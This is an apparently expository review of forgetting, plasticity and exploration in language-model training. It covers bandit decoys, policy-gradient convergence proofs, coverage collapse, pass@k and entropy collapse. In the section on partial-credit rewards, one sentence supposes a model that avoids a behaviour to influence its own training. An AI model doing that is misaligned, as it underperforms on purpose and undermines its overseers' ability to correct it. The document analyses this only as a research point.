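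A language model can write an approximation of its old training data, so that data need not be lost when training moves on. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2 million parameters on addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and a second kind of addition, one after the other. Accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. The forgetting disappeared when they had the model generate examples of the earlier tasks before each new one and mixed these into the training. A larger, instruction-tuned model produced text resembling its pretraining data when given only a beginning-of-text marker. Penalising changes to its predictions on this text almost eliminated forgetting while the model learned a language for designing computer chips.

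A network's parameters can therefore hold a usable record of its past that ordinary fine-tuning still damages. The record also takes up limited capacity. Marek and colleagues trained small models mainly on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model that had seen 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without losing English. A model that had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter was close to capacity and lost some English with every gain in Spanish, even with replay. The greedy learner has no such tradeoff, because its table has a permanent place for each arm.

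Replay, which mixes old data into the training set, changes the optimum of supervised training. In a simplified model, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives that if a fraction λ of the training data is old, the best-fitting model gives the old behaviour a share of exactly λ. Without replay, that share is zero. The reinforcement learning objective in the same analysis avoids this loss, but its target is assumed to include the old behaviour already, so part of the protection comes from that assumption.

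### Recovery before an example returns

Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, found a case where a model's loss on a document began to fall before the model saw the document again. Fading memory implies that the loss should keep rising until then. They fine-tuned a language model with 1 billion parameters on 100 news articles, taking ten gradient steps on each, and went through the articles five times in the same order. During the second pass, the loss on the first article rose until about the sixtieth article, then began to fall. By the time the first article returned, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the other articles on each pass, the loss kept rising until the first article returned.

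An average, a window or a separate, exponentially fading record of each article would not produce this curve. The order of the articles must have left a trace in the weights, because the main experiments used plain gradient descent, which has no hidden optimiser state, and Yang and colleagues never placed two articles in the same input. The effect was stronger with Adam, even though they reset its running averages before every article. Their early evidence suggests that the model comes to represent neighbouring articles similarly, so training on one also helps with the others. Training on an article helped with the one before it nearly as much as with the one after it.

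The recovery was much stronger in a model with 410 million parameters than in one with 160 million, and larger models generally recovered more. This recovery made the fixed order useful for an agent that has to perform well on whatever comes next. From the second pass on, the billion-parameter model's average loss on each article just before training on it was 1.03 in the fixed order and 1.51 with shuffling. Language models are rarely trained with such strict repetition, but the recovery still occurred with small random changes to the articles and with cycles of up to 200 articles.

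### Losing the ability to learn

Past training can also affect how well a network learns from new data. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long sequences of tasks built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on reinforcement learning problems. With standard training methods, the deep networks gradually lost plasticity, the ability to learn something new, until they learned no better than a shallow network. This happened across many variations of the network and the learning algorithm. An earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), used thousands of ImageNet tasks and proposed continually resetting selected units during gradient descent as a remedy.

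A greedy learner that keeps averages also becomes less responsive with experience. After 999 rewards from an arm, the next one can move its average by at most 0.001. But a teacher can calculate this effect from the count, and it is limited to the arm that produced the rewards. In a deep network, training on old tasks can make an unrelated new task harder to learn, and no simple count predicts by how much. A teacher who knows the update rule may still find that a good lesson saved for late in training has much less effect than it would have had at the start.

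### Data order in language-model training

Developers often introduce code, mathematics and other specialised text late in pretraining, so the effect of early data on later learning matters in practice. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. For the first half of training, each model was trained on English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish. All the models then trained on the same mostly English data. At every size, the models that started on something other than English ended with a higher loss on English than the models that started on English.

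The models that began with English also saw far more English in total, which could produce the same gap. Harwani and Zheng respond that each half was largely long enough for training to converge. They carried the optimiser's state and the step-size schedule into the second half, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. But running averages like Adam's would have lost almost all trace of the first half after a few thousand steps, so a lasting gap probably comes from the weights or from the smaller steps late in a schedule.

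In small image classifiers, Harwani and Zheng found that early training on random labels did lasting harm to narrow networks and almost none to wide ones. Greater size did not protect the language models in this way, but their training data grew along with their size, so the larger ones had no more spare capacity relative to what they had to learn. Replacing 30% of updates throughout training with updates on a sample of the later English text reduced both the loss on English and the combined loss on English and the early data.

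*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports milder effects from reordering a single mixed collection of text. Models trained in random order and in three orders based on linguistic difficulty went through the same broad phases of learning. In the smaller models, random order produced noisier gradients and more signs of instability late in training, but these differences shrank as model size increased. Sorting by difficulty also changed when the models saw each source of text, so the experiment can't show whether the difficulty order or the timing of the sources mattered.

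### How far shuffling removes the effect of order

A defender of the simple-record assumption can reply that these experiments exaggerate the problem. Engineers usually shuffle the data within a stage of training and reduce the step size over time, and in smaller projects they train on the same examples repeatedly. Each of these practices can make the resulting record depend less on the order of the examples.

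Shuffling keeps the learner from systematically favouring particular rewards. With a step size of 0.5, the rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 in random order give a final estimate of 0.47 on average, slightly below 0.5 because the learner started at 0. A single run can end anywhere from 0.19 to 0.75. Smaller steps narrow this range. For a long random stream of equally likely zeros and ones, the estimate typically strays from 0.5 by about 0.29 with a step size of 0.5, and by about 0.035 with a step size of 0.01.

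Falling step sizes give every reward equal weight only if they fall as 1/n. Step sizes of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05 give four successive rewards weights of 0.26, 0.34, 0.10 and 0.05, so the first two count for more than the last two. Once outputs share parameters, even 1/n step sizes don't guarantee equal weight. Suppose a linear model with two weights, starting at zero, is trained on the input (1,0) with target 1 and the input (1,1) with target 0. With step sizes of 1 and then 1/2, its weights end at (0.5, −0.5) if (1,0) comes first and at (0.5, 0) if (1,1) comes first.

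Repeated passes over the two examples gradually remove the effect of their order. With a constant step size of 0.5, each pass after the first removes a quarter of the remaining error in either order, and the weights approach (1, −1), the only pair that fits both examples. This may be part of the reason Mingard and colleagues' networks, which were trained with repeated passes over a fixed dataset until they made no errors, agreed so well with a formula that ignores order. But a large network has many weight settings that fit its data, and the order of the examples can influence which one it reaches.

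Large language models also get less help from repetition because, as Yang and colleagues note, pretraining typically uses each document only once. Shuffling data within a training stage doesn't change the order of the stages. When a model learns to use tools after pretraining, it gets no further evidence about the rest of what it learned in pretraining unless developers replay some of the older data.

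In on-policy reinforcement learning, developers cannot shuffle the whole dataset in advance, because the current policy has to generate each batch. They could store all the responses and reshuffle them later, but the stored responses would still depend on which ones the run drew at the start.

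## Whether a gradient learner gets stuck: the theorems

In on-policy training, the responses a model draws early influence the data it learns from later. One unlucky pair of first rewards could leave the greedy learner with two arms on the worse arm permanently. Theorists have since worked out when greedy learners in general get stuck this way. They have also shown that the simplest policy gradient method always escapes eventually, but that escaping can take longer than anyone could practically train.

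### Decoys

A greedy learner with a wrong belief about the rewards often corrects it, because the arm it plays gives a higher or lower average reward than it expects. The exception is a wrong belief under which the arm that looks best gives exactly the average reward the learner expects. Slivkins and colleagues call this a decoy. Suppose two arms have average rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, but a learner believes the averages are 0.3 and 0.5. It plays the second arm, receives 0.5 on average, as expected, and has no reason to try the first.

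Prior knowledge can rule out a decoy. For example, this false belief is impossible if the learner knows that the two averages add up to 1.2. Slivkins and colleagues call a problem self-identifiable if, for every inferior arm, the arm's true average and the learner's prior knowledge are enough to show that the arm is inferior. A problem is self-identifiable exactly when it has no decoy.

Their main theorem concerns a greedy learner that picks the best-fitting reward function from a finite list containing the true one. If the list contains no decoy, regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds, whatever data the learner starts with. If the list contains a decoy and the learner starts with one reward from each arm, it has a nonzero probability of playing the arm that is best under the decoy in every later round, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of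 rounds.

The proof shows that the learner gets trapped if two events both happen. Each is defined using the gap, which is the smallest amount by which any other function on the list differs from the decoy on an arm where they differ. First, the single starting reward from every arm except the decoy's favourite falls within half a gap of the decoy's prediction. Second, the running average of rewards from the favourite arm stays within half a gap of its true value in every later round. The decoy then fits the data better than any other function on the list, so the learner keeps playing the decoy's favourite arm. This adds no data about the other arms, so their misleading starting rewards are never corrected. The running average can stay this close for ever because it settles towards the true value as rewards accumulate. The two events are independent because they involve different arms, so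 the probability of both is the product of two positive numbers and is itself positive.

The proof guarantees a probability of at least exp(−cK/Δ²), where K is the number of arms, Δ is the gap and c is a constant. This bound may be tiny. With ten arms and a gap of 0.1, it is exp(−1,000c). The actual probability can be much larger, as in the earlier two-arm example, where it was at least 0.15.

Without a decoy, the learner can play an inferior arm only a limited number of times. After enough plays, the arm's running average is so close to its true value that any function with a different value for that arm fits the data worse than the true function. The best-fitting function must therefore give the arm its true value. Self-identifiability then implies that the arm is inferior under that function too, so the learner stops choosing it.

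Little of this success is due to greedy choice. Slivkins and colleagues point out that in a problem without decoys, almost any algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The algorithm only has to stop playing an arm once the data establish the arm's average with confidence and show that the arm is inferior.

### Where greed works

Most of the reward structures that theorists study have decoys in almost every problem. For example, a device might have two switches, each set to +1 or −1, and an average reward of 0.6 × first switch + 0.2 × second switch. The best setting is (+1, +1), with an average reward of 0.8. A learner that estimates the weights as 0.2 and −0.2 chooses (+1, −1) and predicts an average reward of 0.4. The true average for that setting is also 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the learner never corrects its weights, though both are wrong. Slivkins and colleagues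 prove that almost all linear problems of this kind have such a decoy.

If the only known structure is that similar arms have similar average rewards, nearly any suboptimal arm with a positive average can be the best arm in some decoy. The decoy gives that arm its true average, and its rewards decrease with distance from that arm in every direction. If rewards follow a polynomial curve, shifting the curve sideways by one arm and lowering it slightly usually produces a decoy.

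A greedy learner does better in contextual bandits, where it sees some information before each choice, such as a description of the visitor to a news site. A decoy must now predict the correct reward for the arm it ranks highest in every context, which is a much stronger requirement. Suppose each arm's reward is a weighted sum of features that vary from round to round, with the same unknown weights for all arms. Whatever the learner plays, it observes rewards for many different combinations of features, and these eventually determine all the weights. Slivkins and colleagues prove that no decoy exists if each arm's features vary independently of the other arms' and in enough directions, even if the variations are very small.

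The proof fails if one arm depends on a weight that no other arm uses. A learner whose estimate of this weight is much too low avoids the arm, and data from the other arms can't correct the estimate. Varied contexts also don't help when the learner assumes only that similar contexts and arms give similar rewards, because data from one case then doesn't improve its estimates for distant cases.

Language-model training resembles the favourable case in some respects, since prompts vary widely and responses share parameters. But the theorem assumes that the learner's candidates include the truth and that it fits them to all its past data. Also, like the arm with its own weight, a strategy the model has almost never used may depend on parameters that its usual strategies leave unchanged.

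Slivkins and colleagues extend the result to multi-step reinforcement learning and, in a weaker form, to infinite sets of reward functions. In the infinite case, a trapped learner's best-fitting function may keep changing forever while the learner keeps choosing the same arm, so changes in a learner's estimates are not evidence that its behaviour will improve.

### Why a softmax policy keeps sampling

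A policy gradient learner with a softmax policy gives every arm a positive probability, but an arm's probability could shrink so fast that the learner never plays it again. Older convergence results did not exclude this, because they guaranteed only that the gradient would approach zero, and the gradient is also zero for a policy that plays the worst arm with certainty.

Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proved that the method reaches the best arm with probability 1 if the step size is constant and small enough. Previous proofs mostly needed step sizes that shrink over time, to keep random noise in the updates from overwhelming progress. Mei and colleagues showed that the noise fades by itself as the policy gets closer to always choosing one arm. But the step size had to be very small, below about 0.00007 in one four-armed example. *Small steps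 no more* proved the same result for any constant step size, given finitely many arms with distinct average rewards.

The key factor in the drawn arm's update is (1 − probability), which makes the changes shrink as that arm nears certainty. Suppose two arms start with equal scores, the step size is 1, and the policy happens to draw the same arm every time, with a reward of 1 each time. The other arm's probability falls by less with each draw. After t draws it is roughly 1/(2t), or about 1 in 200 after 100 draws and 1 in 2,000 after 1,000.

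Because the sum of 1/(2t) over all t is infinite, the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that the policy will draw the other arm again with probability 1, however long the run of bad luck. Mei and colleagues call this weak exploration. The learner assigns no value to information, but its updates slow down too much for it to stop drawing the other arm permanently.

With two arms, the rest of the proof is short. The policy draws both arms infinitely often, and each update favours the better one in expectation. Random fluctuations accumulate more slowly than these expected gains, so the better arm's probability tends to 1.

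With more arms, the policy might keep alternating between two inferior ones. *Small steps no more* rules this out by contradiction. Suppose the policy draws the best arm only finitely often, and consider the arm with the lowest average reward among those it draws infinitely often. The policy's average reward eventually stays above that arm's, so expected updates push the arm's score down. The best arm's score stays bounded, since the policy has stopped drawing it. The ratio of the low-reward arm's probability to the best arm's therefore cannot grow without limit. This is a contradiction, because the ratio must grow without limit if the policy draws the low-reward arm infinitely often and the best arm only finitely often.

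### Faster methods that commit too soon

Some variants of policy gradient remove the slowdown near certainty that makes the ordinary method inefficient. Normalised policy gradient divides the gradient by its length, so steps stay the same size even where the gradient is tiny. Natural policy gradient rescales the step to account for how the scores affect the probabilities. For a table of independent scores, it adds step size × reward / probability to the score of the arm drawn and leaves the other scores unchanged. This increase does not shrink to zero as the arm nears certainty.

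If the learner knows the true average rewards, both variants converge faster than the ordinary method. If it has to estimate them by sampling arms, both can settle on a bad arm. Suppose one arm always pays 1 and the other always pays 2, the policy starts with a probability of 0.5 for each, and the step size is 1. Half the time, the first draw is the worse arm. Under the natural update, the better arm's probability then drops to 0.12, and if the worse arm keeps coming up, to 0.04, 0.015 and 0.006. These probabilities fall fast enough that their sum is finite, so the better arm has a positive chance of never being drawn, in this case about 0.82. At least 41% of runs therefore stay on the worse arm forever.

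Under the ordinary update, the same first draw leaves the better arm with a probability of 0.27, and the policy is certain to draw it again eventually. Both methods take gradient-based steps on the same objective from the same samples, but only one can be trapped. Knowing that a method is gradient-based is therefore not enough to determine whether it can get trapped like a greedy learner.

### How long "eventually" can be

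*Small steps no more* simulated the ordinary method on four arms with mean rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, running it ten times at each of four step sizes for a million steps per run. Every run with a step size of 1 or 10 converged quickly. One run at 100 and three at 1,000 were still far from the best arm at the end. Another run at 100 stalled for a long time and then recovered, as the theorem predicts every stalled run eventually will.

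The paper leaves open why large steps cause longer stalls, but the two-arm example suggests one reason. After t draws, the neglected arm's probability is about 1/(2 × step size × t), so between draws t₁ and t₂ the arm is expected to come up about ln(t₂/t₁)/(2 × step size) times. For one expected draw of that arm, the run must become about 7 times as long with a step size of 1, and about 485 million times as long with a step size of 10.

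The theorem gives no limit on this delay. It also assumes that each arm has its own independent score and that no two arms have the same average reward. Neither assumption holds when training a language model, because its responses share parameters and a grader that marks answers only right or wrong gives huge numbers of responses the same reward. *Small steps no more* conjectures that the theorem still holds when average rewards are tied, but does not prove it.

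### Coverage can collapse while reward rises

Learning can be slow even without random draws. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask whether a good base model guarantees quick learning under policy gradient with exact gradients, where sampling luck plays no part. They measure a base model's quality by its coverage, the expected number of samples needed to see a best response, averaged over prompts, so lower coverage is better.

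One gradient step of size 1 on three possible responses shows what can go wrong. The average reward starts at 0.05 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0 = 0.530.

| Response | Reward | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.0500 | 0.05 × 0.47 = 0.0235 | 0.0489 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 0.6000 | 0.60 × 0.27 = 0.1620 | 0.6736 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.3500 | 0.35 × (−0.53) = −0.1855 | 0.2776 |

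The average reward rises from 0.530 to 0.588, but the best response becomes less likely. Its advantage over the average is larger than the middle response's, but the update multiplies each advantage by the response's probability, and the middle response is twelve times as likely. The middle response's score therefore rises about seven times as fast, which takes probability away from the best response. After ten steps, the average reward is 0.751, the best response's probability is down to 0.034, and coverage has worsened from 20 expected samples to about 30.

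The decline reverses once the worst response has almost disappeared. The average is then close to 0.8, the middle response stops gaining, and the best response starts to replace it. But if the best response has probability p, each step raises p by only about 0.4p², so recovery takes roughly 2.5/p steps. That is about 80 steps starting from a probability of 0.03, and 2.5 million starting from one in a million.

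Huang and colleagues prove that the decline can be exponentially deep. For any target error ε up to 1/64, they construct a problem with a single prompt, rewards no greater than 1 and a base model that needs at most 6 expected samples to produce a best response. They give each response its own score and allow any constant step size up to 1/5. Before the policy comes within ε of the best possible reward and stays there, it passes through a stage where

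coverage = exp(a quantity proportional to 1/√ε)

and the number of steps required is at least proportional to

coverage at that stage / (step size × √ε)

The constants are unspecified. If the constant in the exponent were 1, coverage would reach about 22,000 for an error of 0.01 and 5 × 10¹³ for an error of 0.001. Average reward rises throughout the collapse and then stays almost flat for a very long time. A developer who watched only the reward would think that training had gone well and then reached the limit of the model's ability, although about six samples from the original model would be enough to find a better answer.

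The theorem shows that such problems exist but does not show that they are common. Huang and colleagues expect the same collapse in practice because their construction is so simple, but this is a conjecture. Collapse on a single prompt also requires partial credit, which lets the policy settle on a decent but inferior answer. If answers to the prompt are only right or wrong, with rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward is the probability of a right answer, so coverage on that prompt cannot worsen while reward rises. With several prompts and shared parameters, average reward could still rise while right answers became rarer on some prompts.

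### Why a penalty fails and resets help

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the KL divergence between the current policy and the base model. Huang and colleagues' lower bound holds for any strength of this penalty, including zero, even though it seems the penalty should stop the policy from losing good responses that the base model already gives.

Suppose the base model gives the best response with probability 1/6. A policy that always gave it would have a divergence of ln 6, or about 1.8, while one that never gave it but kept the other responses in their original proportions would have a divergence of only ln(6/5), or about 0.18. To let the policy come within 0.01 of the best possible reward, the penalty's weight must also be roughly 0.01, so the penalty for dropping the best response altogether is less than 0.002. Huang and colleagues find that in their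 construction the penalty pulls the policy back strongly only after coverage has become exponentially bad.

A heavy penalty would protect coverage but keep the policy close to the base model. With a weight of 1, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty has probabilities proportional to

base probability × exp(reward)

For the three responses, this gives probabilities of 0.075, 0.733 and 0.192. The best response becomes more likely because the formula multiplies its probability by the largest factor, which does not depend on how likely the response already was. But the optimum stays at these probabilities however long training continues.

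The remedy is to keep the heavy penalty and periodically reset its reference policy from the base model to the current policy. If training solves each stage exactly, every reset multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward) again. The probability of the best response then rises to 0.38 after ten stages, 0.82 after twenty and 0.97 after thirty, without ever falling.

Real training only approximates each stage. Huang and colleagues prove that if the errors are small enough, then on most prompts every policy along the way still gives a best response at least half as often as the base model. For a version of PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, they show that the number of gradient steps grows as 1/ε³, up to logarithmic factors, and in proportion to the base model's coverage. Ignoring constants, 1/ε³ is a million for an error of 0.01, more than the 22,000 from the exponential formula. For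 an error of 0.0001, it is 10¹², compared with 10⁴³ from the exponential formula. So the proven advantage may matter mainly when the target error is very small, although the method with resets also converged much faster in a simulation on a variant of their example.

That guarantee covers models whose features stay frozen while training adjusts a final layer, and whose rewards are a linear function of the same features. Still, it gives a reason to reset the reference policy, a step that Huang and colleagues note is already in the training procedures for the DeepSeek and Kimi language models. They also examine clipping, PPO's limit on how much a single response can count after the policy has moved away from the one that sampled it. Clipping reduces the number of samples needed, but in their analysis it does not replace the penalty.

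Resets change the objective, and therefore the learner's path, but the learner remains as myopic as before because each stage still consists of gradient steps on an immediate objective.

### When the base model almost never succeeds

Resets preserve a base model's coverage but cannot add to it. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses models that have frozen features and write a response of N tokens, each chosen from k possibilities. Each prompt has one correct response, which receives a reward of 1, and any other response receives 0. Some setting of the weights scores the correct next token above the alternatives by at least a fixed margin at every position.

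If the base model gives the correct response with probability α, the number of attempts that a variant of policy gradient needs grows roughly as 1/α. This is practical when α is 0.1. But if the base model does no better on a prompt than guessing tokens at random, α is 1/k^N, where k is the vocabulary size and N is the response length in tokens, so the number of attempts grows roughly exponentially with N.

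The number of attempts needed to reach a given error over all prompts depends on what Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call the likelihood quantile. For an error of 5%, this is the base model's lowest probability of being correct after excluding the 5% of prompts where that probability is smallest. If the model is correct with probability 0.1 on 90% of prompts and guesses at random on the other 10%, training can reach an error of 20% without success on any of the harder prompts, and the number of attempts is a multiple of 10. Reaching 5% requires success on some of them, which raises the number of attempts to a multiple of k to the power N.

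They prove that no algorithm, including one that explores deliberately, can do much better in the worst case with this kind of reward. An improved pretraining method does not remove the barrier either, because in the worst case, raising the quantile above random guessing takes about as many labelled examples as supervised training alone would need to reach the target error. The barrier therefore comes from the reward, which carries no information until the learner happens to produce a complete correct response, and not from greed or gradient steps. These worst-case results do not rule out models in which practice on easier prompts transfers to the hard ones.

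In an experiment with 32 kinds of prompt, 128-token responses and 32 possible tokens, the base model had a probability below 10⁻¹² of answering four of these kinds correctly. Ordinary policy gradient made no progress on those four in 4,000 steps of 1,024 responses each. About half a million of those responses would have been to the four hard kinds, so even one success was extremely unlikely. The model improved on them when the reward instead checked the response after every token. Finding the correct response one token at a time takes on the order of 128 × 32, or about 4,000, guesses instead of more than 10¹⁹². The analysis assumes that these intermediate checks are accurate, and many real tasks have no such checker.

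### Trapped for ever or delayed

The four main results concern different learners and make different assumptions, so they don't conflict.

| Result | Learner | Main assumptions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slivkins and colleagues | Greedy, refitted to all past data | Finite list of reward functions that includes the true one | If a decoy exists, trapped for ever with positive probability |
| *Small steps no more* | Softmax policy gradient with sampled rewards | Finitely many arms, distinct averages, one score per arm, constant step size | Reaches the best arm with probability 1, with no limit on the delay |
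| Huang and colleagues | Softmax policy gradient with exact gradients | A constructed problem with one prompt, one score per response and base coverage of at most 6 | Delay exponential in 1/√ε |
| Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu | Any learner with access to a base model | Right-or-wrong reward for whole responses, worst case over problems | Attempts can grow exponentially with response length |

No finite run can distinguish a trapped learner from a delayed one, since both produce the same flat reward curve, but they call for different fixes. A greedy learner stuck on a decoy arm will stay there however long it runs, though restarting may avoid the trap because the learner got there through bad luck. Restarting doesn't help the policy in Huang and colleagues' construction, because its training involves no randomness and would follow the same path again. That policy needs a different objective,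 or best responses sampled from the original base model. If the base model almost never succeeds, the learner needs more informative rewards or demonstrations.

The distinction also matters for Turner's example of the AI that never presses its reward button. Even if, contrary to his view, the theorem in *Small steps no more* applied to such an agent and the policy were certain to press the button eventually, the first press could come long after training ended.

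## What experiments show about exploration in language models

No theorem gives the time that an actual language model needs to find a response it rarely produces, but experiments can measure it. They need to distinguish whether training finds new behaviour, which depends on what the model samples while its parameters are changing, from whether the trained model explores when it acts with fixed parameters. A model could find a rare solution during training and still act greedily on bandit problems.

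### Raising and lowering the starting probability

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) changed how likely models were to give a film quotation about life and a box of chocolates, then tested whether the models learned to give it through reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned one version of each model on film lines, 20% of which were the quotation, to make it more likely. They trained a second version against the quotation until it almost never appeared. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only responses that contained the whole quotation. The table gives the share of 10,000 samples that contained it before and after reinforcement learning.

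| Model | Raised version: before | After | Unchanged model: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% | 100.0% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% | 99.6% | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% | 98.7% | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% | 92.5% | 0.31% | 0.71% |

All the suppressed versions started and ended at 0.00%, as did the unchanged Qwen3-8B, although it was the largest of the four models. Zero successes in 10,000 samples are still consistent with a true probability of up to about 0.03%, so these models may have been extremely slow rather than permanently stuck.

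The models in the intermediate cases seem to have been learning slowly. The unchanged Qwen2-7B made little progress for 40 steps and then learned the quotation almost perfectly. Clay and colleagues describe Qwen3-1.7B as failing entirely, although their results show a rise from 0.48% to 10.0%. Under the plain policy gradient formula, the probability p of a rare response grows by an amount proportional to p² at each step. The expected number of samples needed to see the response, 1/p, therefore falls by about the same amount at each step. This number fell from 208 to 10 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 323 to 141 for Qwen2-1.5B. These reductions, 198 and 182, are similar, as the formula predicts for runs of equal length. Two runs cannot establish the pattern, but they suggest that the models needed more training steps rather than that they were stuck.

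Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with one problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 128 samples per measurement. Training rewarded only the correct final answer. The version whose starting probability of answering correctly had been raised went from 26.6% to 85.9% correct, and the unchanged model went from 3.92% to 10.2%. The unchanged model's gain is about eight more correct answers, which is close to what chance could produce. Starting probability cannot fully explain the results, since Qwen2-7B learned the quotation almost perfectly from a slightly lower starting probability.

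More informative rewards helped much more. On the AIME problem, a second language model gave partial credit for five intermediate steps, and the unchanged model reached 92.2%. For the quotation, Clay and colleagues gave higher rewards to outputs that needed fewer edits to match the target. Qwen3-1.7B then produced the exact quotation nearly half the time. But the version with a raised probability matched the quotation less often than it had with the all-or-nothing reward, probably because a near miss now earned almost full credit.

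With partial credit on the AIME problem, the suppressed model's average reward rose to about 0.6, so it learned some of the steps, but it never gave the right answer in the final test. The same problem would arise with a model that avoided a behaviour to influence its own training, because the reward can strengthen only what the model samples.

### What pass@k measures

Most of the dispute over new behaviour uses a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

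probability of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.02. Training raises the first probability to 0.9 but lowers the second to 0.001.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@32 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11% | 49% | 74% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% | 52% | 61% |

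The trained model is four times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model solves more of the test when it has many attempts. Researchers call this pattern sharpening. Training shifts probability from rarer solutions to ones that the base model already gives fairly often.

### The sharpening dispute

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also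 report that pass@256 fell during training while pass@1 rose.

Because a model might reach some right answers by luck in so many attempts, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had given at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found that the base model already assigned reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions expanded what a model could solve.

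Many of these models were trained with GRPO, which scores responses in a way that helps explain the limit. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one response in eight is right, the result is about 2.65 for the right response and about −0.38 for each wrong one, so the update strongly reinforces a rare success. If all eight are wrong, every result is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get all eight wrong 92% of the time.

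Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, designed a training method around these all-wrong groups. They trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round, they sampled 256 attempts per problem to find problems the current model could barely solve or not solve at all. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 such problems and continued with ordinary GRPO. Average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks ended 9.8 points above that of the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average by 0.5 points, which supports the claim that such training adds little but suggests only slight narrowing.

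This is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning itself because the learner was trained with a teacher's solutions, and Yue and colleagues already accepted that a stronger model can teach new solutions. Cai and colleagues add that very few teacher solutions may be enough if they are provided where the learner gets no reward. They also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded what a model could solve, which would fit a learner that is slow rather than trapped.

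Clay and colleagues present their results with partial credit as a direct challenge to the sharpening view. They report that the model combined partial steps into solution paths unlike those in the fine-tuning data. However, the model could already solve the AIME problem by the measure that Yue and colleagues use, because a model that succeeds 3.92% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. The quotation, at 0.48%, would appear within 256 attempts about 71% of the time. The experiment shows that better rewards can make a rare behaviour common much faster, but the models that started at zero remained there.

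Part of the disagreement comes from treating problems a base model rarely solves as problems it cannot solve. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has only a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256. Training that raises its success rate to one in 20 will make the problem look newly solvable, although it has only amplified something the base model could already do. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. Pass@k therefore measures what a model can find in a practical number of attempts, which is also what matters for on-policy training.

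### Why diversity falls

Researchers usually track diversity during training with entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. With two possible responses, entropy is 0.69 if they are equally likely, 0.33 if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.06 if they are 0.99 and 0.01. Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in entropy during training, after which the model keeps sampling much the same responses.

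Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, analyse how a small policy gradient step changes entropy. If the sampled response is likely enough, a reward above the group's average lowers entropy and a reward below it raises entropy. In their tests on a 4-billion-parameter model, the entropy-lowering updates dominated because correct responses were consistently more probable than wrong ones, although GRPO's deviations from the average reward cancel within each group. The condition on likelihood is needed because penalising a very unlikely response makes the most likely response even more dominant, which Ren and Sutherland described as the squeezing effect.

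Li and colleagues control entropy by choosing which responses enter the update. When entropy is below a target, they leave out the above-average responses, and when it is above it, they leave out the below-average ones. A target that started high and fell gradually worked best. They report that the model kept improving for up to four times as long before levelling off, and that pass@32 on AIME 2025 was 50% higher than with the baseline method. Entropy collapse is common in policy gradient training, but engineers can prevent it without giving up gradient steps.

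Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, studied the loss of diversity in a task where they could count every correct answer. They trained a very small transformer to write a route between two points in a network of 100 points. The model first imitated sample routes, then received a reward of 1 for any valid route. With this reward, it found correct routes missing from its original data and became more accurate on new pairs of points, while further imitation of the old data made it less accurate. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, it reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs but eventually produced only one route for each pair. Continued training after diversity had fallen also reduced accuracy on new pairs.

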